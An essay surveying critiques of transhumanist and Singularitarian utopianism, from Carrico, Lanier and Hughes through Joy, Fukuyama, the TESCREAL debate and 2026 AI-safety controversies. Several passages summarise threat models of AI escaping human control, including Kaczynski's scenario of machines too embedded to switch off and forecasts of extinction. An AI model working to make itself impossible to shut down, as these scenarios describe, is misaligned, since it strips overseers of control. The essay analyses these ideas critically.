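Wanting something far better than the present isn't naive in itself. When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, nobody had ever eradicated a human disease. But the organisers had a vaccine, a way of finding outbreaks and governments to pay for the work, and they would have known if they were failing. Four marks separate a naive utopia from a plan like that:

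1. People describe a perfect end state, in which nothing is left to improve.
2. They give no account of the way there.
3. They are silent about politics and distribution, meaning who decides, who pays and who benefits.
4. They are certain that it will come.

### Carrico and the three "supers"

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised the movement for years on his blog. He wasn't an enemy of technology, and from 2004 to 2008 he held a fellowship at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom and Hughes had founded. Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, argued that transhumanists take three ordinary aims and inflate them until they resemble the attributes of God:

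| Attribute of God | Inflated aim | Ordinary aim behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Well-supported knowledge |
| Omnipotence | Superlongevity | Healthcare that people consent to |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Wealth that people hold in common |

Carrico called this kind of talk superlative. In his view, a word like "superlongevity" is exciting because it appeals to the old wish not to die, but it sounds possible only because doctors really do cure people. He thought those who use the word then lose interest in the doctors' work and in arguments about who gets treated.

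Carrico also thought the inflated aims were incoherent, because theologians have never reconciled God's attributes. If God can do anything, it is hard to see how God can already know everything that will happen. But Carrico granted that no technology could deliver unlimited powers. The paradoxes therefore don't arise for a machine that is merely much cleverer than people, or for a life of a thousand years.

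The parallels are also loose. A long life is only a small part of omnipotence, and Carrico changed "superlongevity" to "supercapacitation" in *A Superlative Schema* (2007), a revised version on his own blog. A huge supply of goods is not the same as goodness. The movement's nearest equivalent to a benevolent God was Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, which the activists came to treat as an unsolved problem.

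Carrico's political argument doesn't depend on the parallels. He saw politics as the work of reconciling what different people want in a world they have to share. Superabundance seems to make that work unnecessary. If cheap machines will soon produce whatever anyone wants, nobody has to settle how much the rich should pay towards the poor.

In a summary in P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, Carrico argued that superlative talk distorts public decisions about technology in three ways: it plays on the panic and greed that rapid change already causes, it reduces a complicated set of choices to a simple drama that suits lazy people and lazy media, and it helps established interests bypass democratic debate by claiming special knowledge of the future. He included talk of "existential risk", meaning threats to humanity's survival, in this criticism because he thought it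 steered decisions towards corporations and the military.

These effects are plausible, but Carrico mostly asserted them. For example, he wrote that loose talk about nanotechnology had made it almost impossible to discuss sensible regulation of nanoscale research, but he did not point to a particular decision that had gone wrong.

### Anissimov accepts the description

Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger who worked for the Singularity Institute, gladly accepted Carrico's three terms, calling them "a perfect summary of what we want and need". He thought reaching them would be "incredibly challenging, but seemingly inevitable", as long as civilisation kept progressing and people didn't blow themselves up or fall under a global fundamentalist dictatorship. He couldn't promise success within his readers' lifetimes, but he asked why they shouldn't try.

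Carrico answered that these aren't goals, because a goal changes what people do. He thought that declaring support for superlongevity only tells other enthusiasts that one belongs. The prediction that medicine will one day defeat death doesn't help anyone working on a particular disease.

He then argued that Anissimov faced a dilemma. If Anissimov just wanted better medicine, software and manufacturing, almost everyone agreed with him and he didn't need a movement. If he wanted to use them for some other project, he couldn't rely on the authority of the scientists doing the work.

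This leaves out the common case where people who all want better medicine disagree about what to fund. Someone who thinks researchers could slow ageing itself will want to spend less on the separate diseases of old age and more on their shared causes, which is a goal in Carrico's sense.

An anonymous reader of Carrico's blog gave a good example of how beliefs about the far future can affect a decision today. Suppose a health service has to choose between saving a five-year-old and saving a fifty-year-old. If either would live to 80 once saved, the child would gain 75 years and the adult 30, so the child would gain two and a half times as much. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that medicine will improve in time for the child, but not the adult, to live to 1,000. The child's expected gain becomes 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 995 = 167 years, more than five times the adult's.

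Carrico replied that he didn't object to foresight or models, as long as people considered several scenarios and started from the present, with all its competing interests. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the 10% should count. The example also supports his worry, since well over half of the child's expected years come from a probability that nobody can check.

Anissimov was weaker on how technology would be distributed. He wrote that the first step towards making a technology available to everyone is to make it available to someone. That is true, but most political arguments are about the later steps.

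### Lanier's objection from bad software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked similar hopes from inside the computer industry. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to a set of six beliefs that he found among his colleagues. The first five were:

- Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
- People are nothing more than such patterns.
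- Subjective experience is unreal or unimportant.
- Something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and culture.
- Software will improve along with hardware.

The sixth belief was that computers would soon take control of life and matter and transform both, perhaps around 2020. Lanier wanted readers to judge his case against it separately from his views on the other five.

His main point was that someone would have to write the software. Computers were becoming about twice as fast every year and a half, but he saw no sign that programs were improving nearly as fast. Ten years earlier, a program that indexed the files on his laptop had taken about an hour. His new laptop was far faster and had far more storage, but the same job took all night.

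Part of the explanation is mathematical. If a program has to compare every file with every other, doubling the number of files quadruples the number of comparisons, so a computer that is twice as fast still takes twice as long. Disk capacity had also grown faster than the speed of the connections used to read disks, and large programs were full of old code that broke when anyone changed it.

Lanier didn't expect programs to get much better by evolving, because the parts of a system that change quickly don't seem to change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He joked that if hardware kept improving and software didn't, the result would be "a planet of helpdesks", with almost everyone employed to keep the computers running.

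Lanier's objection was serious in 2000 because it identified a missing step, but it has since lost much of its force. He doubted that a neural network, a program that learns from examples, could grow until it rewrote its own operating system, but large neural networks now write working software. He was right that faster chips would not be enough without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", since researchers also had to invent new network designs and training methods.

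Lanier's fears about inequality depended less on whether software improved. He expected technology to widen the gap between the very rich and everyone else until they might hardly look like the same species. If software stayed bad, treatments that nearly abolished death would be expensive, and those who could afford them would become "virtual Gods to the rest of us". If software became good, the treatments would be cheap, but so would terrible biological weapons. People would have political choices to make in either case, which is why he objected strongly to a doctrine of "historical predestination". He thought Marxists had made the same mistake, and insisted that particular people would be responsible for whatever happened.

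The Extropians took the essay better than one might expect. On their mailing list, Dan Fabulich called it "a fantastically good piece of work". Anders Sandberg was less impressed overall but found some of it "rather tonic". He agreed that there was a lot of badly thought-out "fluff" about the technological end of history, and cheerfully admitted to writing some of it. In his reply on Edge, *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil agreed with at least one of Lanier's objections, because he didn't dismiss subjective experience either.

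### Who would benefit?

Goertzel asked the same question of the Extropians in *The Extropian Creed* (September 2000). He liked many of them and shared their impatience with governments that restrict what people do to their own minds and bodies. But he thought combining transhuman technology with an uncompassionate libertarianism was dangerous.

His most striking evidence is a 1993 conversation in which the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social and economic effects of intelligent robots. Moravec called them largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of life on Earth, and that what mattered in the long run was what remained. He asked whether it matters to anyone now that the dinosaurs died out. When Dery said he wouldn't compare failed reptiles with people at the bottom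 of the economic ladder, Moravec replied that he would.

Goertzel acknowledged that Moravec was playing devil's advocate in his remark. Moravec was also speaking for himself, as he was a hero to the Extropians but not their spokesman. Max More's ideal, by contrast, was a superior person who would "exude benevolence". Goertzel thought the contradiction between Moravec and More was both the movement's core weakness and one of its main sources of energy.

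Goertzel found the same contradiction in his friend Sasha Chislenko, an Extropian who had left the Soviet Union and designed software that recommends things to people based on other people's ratings. Chislenko once told him, only half joking, that sellers should meter air and let anyone who couldn't pay suffocate. This exaggerated a standard libertarian argument, that people pollute the air because nobody owns it. In practice Chislenko was unfailingly generous and gave his ideas away online.

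Goertzel accepted that free markets might turn out to be the best way to help the poor, but it bothered him that the Extropians paid so little attention to whether the help would arrive. When he suggested on their mailing list that compassion might be a universal value, members replied with some abuse and some refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, then returned to their earlier discussion. Goertzel decided not to pay for the subscription that the list required after the first thirty days.

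An unhappy exchange on a mailing list doesn't prove much about a whole movement, and Goertzel based his argument on people he happened to know. But the Dery conversation raises a problem for the word "utopian", because Moravec wasn't promising the people of his own time a perfect life and didn't seem to think the future had to be good for them.

### An old tradition with characteristic errors

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, defended the ambition but criticised what the Singularitarians had made of it. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) traced the ambition to Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* of 1626, a novel about an island without poverty or slavery. Scientists there work on "the prolongation of life", the control of pain and the creation of new species.

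Hughes traced the idea through the Enlightenment. In 1769 the French philosopher Denis Diderot imagined machines that might have minds and brains that could be taken apart and later put back together. The Marquis de Condorcet, Benjamin Franklin and William Godwin thought that people could eventually conquer death as well as oppression. In the nineteenth century Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, a novel about a socialist future with physically improved citizens, inspired hundreds of political clubs.

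This history shows that the hopes extend beyond Californian libertarians and can come with a politics. Many of the people on Hughes's list wanted to change society as much as the body. In his surveys of the World Transhumanist Association in 2003, 2005 and 2007, members on the left outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. But a long history doesn't make an idea sound, and Hughes acknowledged that the most influential such movement in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries was eugenics. He added that nearly all present-day transhumanists reject any control over who has children.

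Hughes had already tried to work out where such hopes go wrong. Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will end and a perfect one will replace it, with a redeemer to defeat evil and raise up the righteous. He counted revolutionary socialism and fascism as secular examples. He thought that this way of thinking leads people to misjudge catastrophic risks and what to do about them. A blog post, *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), lists four errors from his chapter, and the groups Hughes described in 2012 supply an example of each:

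- Utopian optimists see wonderful opportunities and neglect the risks. Hughes thought few people in the movement were as sunny as Kurzweil about the average person's prospects.
- Apocalyptic pessimists make the opposite mistake. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis expected something more like the film *The Terminator*.
- Fatalists think that people can't affect the outcome, so they do nothing. Hughes complained that most Singularitarians dismissed wars, bans and simple incompetence as unlikely to stop technology on its way to the Singularity.
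- Exclusive messianists think that only their own small group can save everyone. Hughes put the Singularity Institute here, and called its attempt to build a machine that would protect humanity "a form of magical thinking".

Hughes thought people could keep their millennial hopes, and the energy those hopes provide, if they watched out for the errors.

His classification is more useful than a general charge of utopianism because the errors call for different remedies. An optimist needs to think harder about risk, while a fatalist needs a reason to act. The charge of messianism, however, depends on the facts. If the first superintelligence would decide everyone's future, the few people building it would be right to think they matter enormously.

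Yudkowsky had objected to this vocabulary in January 2002, when Hughes wrote that most Extropians had adopted "a form of millennial apocalyptic". Yudkowsky called the term prejudicial and its use unjustified. Hughes had also complained that members dismissed the dangers of new technology as acceptable or easy to fix. That became a poor description of the institute over the next few years, as its staff came to work mainly on the dangers of AI.

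Hughes wasn't a neutral observer either. He belonged to the transhumanist left, which wanted public funding, safety rules and equal access to new treatments. By his own account, libertarians and Singularitarians had campaigned in 2009 to push the left off the board of the World Transhumanist Association. This may explain some of his tone, for instance when he wrote that most Singularitarians expected to be among the lucky few who would merge with superintelligence. He quoted Moravec at length on this point but gave no survey of what most Singularitarians expected.

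### Would a perfect world be dull?

Some critics thought nobody would enjoy a perfect world even if it came. George Orwell complained that the inhabitants of literary utopias are dreary and mostly want to avoid fuss. The wiki entry *Fun Theory* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that conservatives treat "the prospect of endless boredom" as a conclusive argument against longer lives. He thought the objection was worth answering because people are unlikely to work towards a future they can't imagine wanting.

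Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with Fun Theory, which he first sketched in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) and expanded into a series of essays in 2008 and 2009. One of its questions is whether people who lived for a very long time would run out of fun.

Yudkowsky approached this question in *Complex Novelty* through Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, a character who lives as a program, has written more than three hundred comic operas and studied the brain for 67 years. He now carves table legs. He has made 162,329 and enjoys the work thoroughly because he has altered his own mind to find it fascinating. Yudkowsky found the passage "utterly horrifying" and asked whether anyone would really be reduced to this.

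He began with the bad news that learning is fun but leaves less fun to be had. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time discovers general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. They learn much less from a second cube, and may learn little more even from a four-dimensional version. Smarter people spot such similarities sooner, so it seems they should get bored sooner.

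A chimpanzee can't enjoy a Rubik's Cube. The problems worth working on lie between the trivial and the impossible, and as a mind grows, some become too easy while others come within reach. Judging from the step between chimpanzees and humans, Yudkowsky thought that a growing mind gains many more of these problems than it loses. The number of problems that a mind of size *N* can represent grows roughly as 2^*N*, but even if the number worth solving grows only as *N*², a mind ten times as large would have a hundred times as many to choose from.

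Yudkowsky used a result about Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers, to argue against the possibility that there are only a limited number of deep ideas to discover. The Busy Beaver problem is to find the longest time that a machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. The answers for one to five states are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps.

No single program can work out, for every size of machine, the maximum number of steps a machine of that size can run before stopping. Such a program could also tell whether any given machine ever stops, by running it for that many steps and checking whether it was still going. Alan Turing proved that no program can do that for every machine. No fixed set of methods is therefore enough, and larger machines will keep requiring new ideas. Yudkowsky called this suggestive but not conclusive.

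A reader replied that he couldn't see why solving one more arbitrary mathematical problem was better than carving one more table leg. The objection is strong because the Busy Beaver result shows there will always be something new to learn, but not that it will be worth learning. Yudkowsky accepted that novelty was only part of the answer. In *31 Laws of Fun*, he added that people need lasting consequences, other people to deal with, and challenges they meet by their own strength.

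In the 2002 version, Yudkowsky aimed to show that a mind could have infinite fun "given infinite time", but under current physics nobody gets infinite time. A mind that never grew would also have to repeat itself eventually, because *N* bits of memory have only 2^*N* possible states. Both limits are too remote to help the critic much. A critic who worries about boredom after ten thousand years needs a reason to think the fun would run out by then, and Yudkowsky's argument makes that unlikely for people who can keep learning and growing.

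Fun Theory also changed the kind of future Yudkowsky was describing. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he argued that a better future would make present-day people uncomfortable because it was better. He thought some things in the modern world would delight Benjamin Franklin and others, including some of the improvements, would horrify him. According to a LessWrong summary of the essay, this exercise made Yudkowsky realise that all his old proposals had been "optimized to sound safe and reassuring", which was similar to what critics of his early utopias had been saying.

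The theory has less to offer on politics. Yudkowsky wanted stable rules that are the same for everyone, with no gods arranging people's lives for them. He also wanted vastly superior minds not to compete with humans, unless people changed so that they no longer minded being unnecessary. These conditions are attractive, but he made them depend entirely on "a good initial choice of rules" without explaining who would make it.

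### How the groups compare

The Extropians rejected the first mark. Goertzel quotes their commitment to "openness to improvement rather than a static utopia", which fits their talk of perpetual progress. They expected free people and markets to produce the technology. This explains who would do the work but not how anyone would, for example, upload a brain. Some members did build things, and Chislenko led a team at Firefly, which Microsoft later bought.

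The Extropians talked about politics constantly but said little about people who might lose out, so they fit the part of the third mark that concerns distribution. The evidence on certainty is mixed. Max More recommended "practical optimism", which is an attitude rather than a forecast, while Goertzel thought many members saw the end of humanity as inevitable.

The Singularity Institute's founders came closest to imagining a perfect, finished world with Apotheosis, but growth without limit isn't a finished state, and Yudkowsky later argued against perfect worlds. Their plan for building a self-improving AI was specific enough that outsiders could see when part of it failed, as when they cancelled their programming language. The plan included much less detail about what would happen afterwards, because they expected the AI to work that out.

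The third mark fits the institute best, since outsiders had no say even under the principle of Globalism. The fourth doesn't fit after 1998, when Yudkowsky stopped assuming that humans would survive.

Kurzweil fits the fourth mark better than anyone. Hughes reports that Kurzweil insisted technology had kept accelerating through wars, plagues and depressions, and predicted that humans and machines would merge by 2050 and solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Kurzweil partly explained how this would happen, citing trends in computing power and proposing to model the brain region by region. But a trend in the price of computing doesn't show how to end hunger, which also depends on wars, wages and governments.

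Kurzweil's circle relied on falling prices to distribute the benefits of new technology. Kurzweil launched Singularity University with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who co-wrote a book arguing that these benefits would quickly reach the poor. Cheap mobile phones are a good precedent for this. Housing and medical care are less encouraging, because new technology can take a long time to make them cheap.

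Kurzweil's picture of the future was also the most comfortable. Maisonneuve (2010) summed up the future described in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as "unlimited energy and great sex", provided by conscious machines. Yudkowsky was among those who objected, and he used to go to Kurzweil's talks and criticise him politely from the audience.

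## The charge that the ideas serve the powerful and do harm

People who laughed at the Singularitarians mostly assumed that nothing would come of their ideas. Other outsiders took the ideas seriously and were alarmed. Some feared that the technology would work, while others feared what rich and powerful people would do because they believed it would. The second fear is a reason for alarm even if all the movement's forecasts are wrong.

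### Two early warnings

Bill Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had co-founded, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Until then he had thought of conscious robots as science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished *Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy felt sure that it understated the dangers.

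The passage in the book that troubled Joy most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Readers learn who wrote it only on the next page. Kaczynski argued that people might hand more and more decisions to machines until society became too complicated to run without them, and turning them off "would amount to suicide". Alternatively, he argued, a small elite might keep control of the machines and have no further use for everyone else. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions "criminally insane" but thought the reasoning needed an answer.

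Joy found an economic version of the same worry in Moravec's work. When a land bridge joined the Americas, mammals from the north displaced nearly all the marsupials of the south within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that robot industries in a completely free market would likewise displace people, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until nobody could afford to live. He added that governments could tax the robots and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

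Joy's own argument was that a robot, an engineered microbe or a nanoscale machine might reproduce, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also expected that people would need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies, not the rare materials and large facilities needed to build a nuclear weapon. He thought computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030.

He proposed "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research that leads to them. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He rejected the main alternatives because fleeing into space would leave most people behind and a defensive shield of nanomachines might itself attack living things. Relinquishment would require inspectors to have access to private companies as well as government laboratories. Engineers would need a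 code of ethics and the courage to expose violations "even at high personal cost".

The movement replied quickly. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), first published on the Extropians' website, called relinquishment unrealistic and complained that Joy had ignored people who had been thinking about these dangers for years. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Yudkowsky had already ruled out bans under the principle of Nonsuppression.

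The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them, which supports those who thought bans would restrain only the honest. But most countries gave the weapons up, so "inevitable" was too strong a word.

Four years later, according to Bostrom (2004) in *Transhumanism*, the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight intellectuals which idea would most threaten humanity's welfare if people embraced it. One of them, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, sat on the American president's bioethics council. He chose transhumanism, and Bostrom's article was a reply to him. Fukuyama (2004), in an article also called *Transhumanism*, admitted that it was tempting to dismiss its followers as "some sort of odd cult", but thought this would be a mistake because ordinary medicine was already moving in the same direction. Drugs and gene therapies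 that treat illness can also enhance healthy people, and each small step looks reasonable.

Fukuyama feared mainly for equality. He thought people have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters more than their differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. If some people changed that essence, they might claim more rights than those they left behind, and people in poor countries would probably be left behind first. He also thought good and bad traits are connected, so people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either.

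People already differ greatly in intelligence, though, and hardly anyone thinks a brilliant physicist should get extra votes. If equal rights can survive those differences, they may survive larger ones. Fukuyama's political worry is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on a human essence. He pointed out that women and black Americans had to fight for rights that the Declaration of Independence seemed to promise to everyone. A much more capable minority might be able to deny others such rights permanently. He proposed no law or treaty, only humility about changing human nature. Because he wrote about biotechnology rather than superintelligence, his criticism applies more to the Extropians than to Yudkowsky's activists.

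### The TESCREAL thesis

Joy and Fukuyama had worried about what people might build later. By 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Critics asked where the goal of building it had come from. Gebru, the founder of the research institute DAIR, and Torres answered with the acronym TESCREAL and set out their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024.

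The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is mainly Goertzel's vision of people merging with technology and eventually re-engineering space and time. Rationalism is the outlook of the community that grew up around LessWrong. Longtermism is the view that how people's actions affect the very long-term future is among the most important considerations in ethics.

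Torres had introduced the idea to a wider public in a June 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres described the seven ideologies as one thing that has developed since the late 1980s, each new ideology growing out of earlier ones. According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres based their argument in the academic paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. They concluded that these ideologies "drive the AGI race", although they accepted that not everyone who works on AGI believes in them.

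The historical links are real. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel all took part in the Extropian scene, Yudkowsky started LessWrong, and effective altruists later paid for much of his institute's work. The case for linking effective altruism's origins to this scene is weaker. Torres presented effective altruism as what happened when Rationalists turned to ethics. In *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell instead traces it to utilitarian philosophers who wanted to help distant people as much as near ones and recommended measures such as mosquito nets.

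Torres also used the label in two ways. Early in the Truthdig article, a TESCREAList is someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies. Later, it is anyone "linked to more than one". The looser definition is far too broad. It would arguably have covered Torres, who gave talks at Bostrom's institute and spent about a decade promoting longtermism, which they call an offshoot of effective altruism.

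Gebru and Torres's account of present harm depends less on this history. They argue that engineers can't make a system safe unless they know what it is for, because they can't otherwise design the right tests. A company that claims to be building a machine for every purpose has no defined set of uses to test. They add that large models use a great deal of energy, and that marginalised people bear more than their share of the damage. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page about the paper, they say that companies use "the language of 'safety'" to avoid accountability.

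The critics are right that nobody can test every use of a general system, but people can test whether it helps with particular dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computers. The difficulty of testing would also be the same if a company built the system purely for money, so it is not evidence that ideology is to blame.

### Eugenics and race

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to improve the population by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within a single generation. They regard the TESCREAL ideologies as examples of the second wave. Their main link between the two waves is Julian Huxley, an early advocate of transhumanism who was president of the British Eugenics Society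 from 1959 to 1962.

That link is real, but the ideas have other sources too. Hughes traced the same hopes back to Bacon and Diderot, long before Galton, and found that nearly all present-day transhumanists reject control over who has children. The first wave was monstrous because it was coercive, so a movement that leaves the choice to individuals differs from it in the most important respect. Fukuyama's question still applies to free choices, however. If some parents enhance their children, others may feel they have to do the same.

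Evidence about present attitudes is more relevant than ancestry. In 1996 Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that "Blacks are more stupid than whites", and used a racial slur. He later apologised for the slur, but according to Torres he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Torres also quotes a passage in which Bostrom lists, among threats to humanity's future, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, though Bostrom went on to argue in the same paper that evolution would be too slow for this to matter. The e-mail is strong evidence of Bostrom's views when he wrote it, but showing that racism is widespread in seven communities would require surveying their members and comparing them with similar people elsewhere.

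In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing at the Open University in Britain, argued that race matters at a deeper level. He was responding to Geraci's work on Apocalyptic AI. Geraci had written of "our traditionally religious concerns", and Ali asked whose concerns these were. He thought Geraci had treated a white, Western experience as universal, and he found only two references to race in the works he consulted.

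Ali's explanation begins with what he calls White Crisis, the anxiety white people feel when others challenge their dominance. Europeans once justified ruling other peoples by treating them as less than human. Ali suggests that as those peoples won recognition as human, the dividing line moved up to separate ordinary humans from transhumans. He calls this "algorithmic racism", meaning a rule that reproduces the same hierarchy each time people contest it, rather than biased software.

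Ali also connects the movement with medieval Christian hostility to Islam. Several scholars see the monk Joachim of Fiore's prophecy of a coming age of the spirit as a distant source of Apocalyptic AI, and Joachim identified the Muslim ruler Saladin with the Antichrist. But a similarity between attitudes so far apart in time doesn't show that one came from the other.

Ali's most direct evidence is that the people involved are overwhelmingly white, male and Western. This can help explain whose problems they noticed, but many professions in the same countries had a similar membership. His theory also does not easily explain the Chinese companies now competing to build advanced AI, since white anxiety can hardly be their motive. Ali claimed only that White Crisis contributes to transhumanism, not that it causes it, and he allowed that its role might be "merely rhetorical". These qualifications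 make the theory more plausible but harder to test.

### Brennan's reply

Ozy Brennan objected in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, that the label groups together people who disagree about almost everything that matters. Brennan's main example was Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who for a time described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList". Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to wipe out humanity and wants an indefinite pause in research, while Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history. Andreessen blames those who would delay it for the deaths of people it could have saved.

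Brennan did find some use for the label. Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree that there is nothing unique about human minds, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. They resemble each other as Republicans and Democrats would to a medieval peasant, since both parties accept elections and equal laws. Torres had also said that both camps share a background. The dispute is about how much follows from these shared assumptions, which can explain why two people argue about AI but not which of them will build it.

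Brennan thought Torres was wrong to treat everyone who accepts one of the ideas as if they accepted the rest. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in living forever. Brennan's essay ends by challenging Torres's call for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", asking what would then happen to premature babies who need machines to breathe. For most of history only half of all children lived to fifteen, and now 96% do. This is a fair challenge to Torres's politics, although Brennan admitted that Torres might have overstated their own position. It doesn't affect the claim about AI companies, because Torres could be wrong about how society should treat technology and still be right about who funded OpenAI.

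### Can a large enough future justify anything?

Torres uses arithmetic to argue that the ideas are dangerous. Bostrom estimated that the future could contain at least 10^58 digital people. If every possible life counts equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40 is worth an expected 10^18 lives, over a hundred million times the number of people now alive.

Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, also by Torres, repeats an example from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. In it, the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. One millionth of 10^58 future lives is 10^52, far more than Germany's population of about 80 million, so a president who trusted the arithmetic might destroy the whole country. Häggström was broadly sympathetic to longtermism, but this example made him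 uneasy.

Brennan answered that philosophers treat such results as paradoxes to solve and that almost nobody acts on them. People who devote their lives to AI risk don't think the chance of disaster is one in a million. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is about 800 million of the people alive today, even without counting anyone in the future. Brennan therefore thought the real disagreement was about how dangerous AI is, not about ethics. Brennan's view is right for most decisions, but enormous numbers still make it hard to say when a sacrifice would be too large.

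### The heirs divide

Yudkowsky was once in a hurry to create a superintelligence, but he later wanted a ban on building one. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, he predicted that if anyone built AGI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was "that literally everyone on Earth will die". He proposed an international treaty banning its development, which countries would enforce with conventional military strikes if necessary, even at some risk of nuclear war.

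After his reversal, he still thought that someone would build a superintelligence unless something stopped them, and that the first one would settle everyone's fate. But he no longer believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would be good. The threat of force answers his objection from 2000 that a ban would only move the research to rogue states.

When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people were "allowed to die to prevent AGI", he replied that enough should survive to form a viable population. Torres took 40,000 as a cautious estimate of a viable population, subtracted it from the world's population, and concluded that Yudkowsky would accept more than eight billion deaths. The reply is shocking, but it follows from his premise that AGI would certainly kill everyone, since any outcome with survivors would be better. Someone less certain would have to compare the risks. If they count only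 people alive today and think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, they shouldn't accept a treaty with more than a 10% chance of causing an equally deadly war.

Brennan pointed out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and asked how anyone would enforce one without a military threat. Governments have accepted some risk of nuclear war in many other disputes since 1945, so Yudkowsky's reasoning is less unusual than Torres suggested.

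Torres had a second reason to fear the movement's pessimists. A whistleblower had sent Torres the minutes of a 2022 workshop on AI safety in Berkeley, where someone had proposed "be Ted Kaczynski" as a solution and someone else had suggested mailing bombs to AI companies, followed by "lol". Torres admitted it wasn't clear how serious the participants were. Torres had also received anonymous threats. Brennan condemned the threats but denied that they showed anything special about the movement, because critics of popular films get death threats too.

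Some people, whose views fall between Yudkowsky's and Andreessen's, consider advanced AI very dangerous and build it anyway, hoping to do so more safely than their rivals. This position became much harder to defend in public on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development.

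Coxon's argument was more limited than the headlines suggested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure they were under, not fake, and said private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. Hubinger, who also worked at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He thought the company was doing its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. Although they shared this fear, Coxon left the company and Hubinger stayed.

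Some sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Coxon's case is evidence that this motive doesn't explain his own beliefs. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, so he kept some financial interest in the industry. But his warning led a senator to propose a ban, which was unlikely to make those shares more valuable.

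### From a joke to a threat

John Horgan, an American science journalist, kept his view of the movement's forecasts but changed his mind about how much the movement mattered. In 2008 he was the "token skeptic" at the Singularity Summit, where he debated Kurzweil. The audience laughed when he said he had once become a godlike cosmic computer on a drug trip and hadn't enjoyed it. Horgan (2025) recalled in *The Singularity Cult* that he had thought the movement was harmless at the time.

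By October 2025, Horgan found Singularitarianism frightening because of ChatGPT and Donald Trump. ChatGPT had surprised him, and he accepted that such programs were already changing the culture. Some of the world's richest men now believed in a version of the Singularity and had grown close to Trump, who was boosting investment in AI and cutting its regulation. Horgan still held the view he had published in 2008, that the Singularity was a pseudoscientific fantasy, but he feared what its believers would do to the environment, jobs and democracy while pursuing it.

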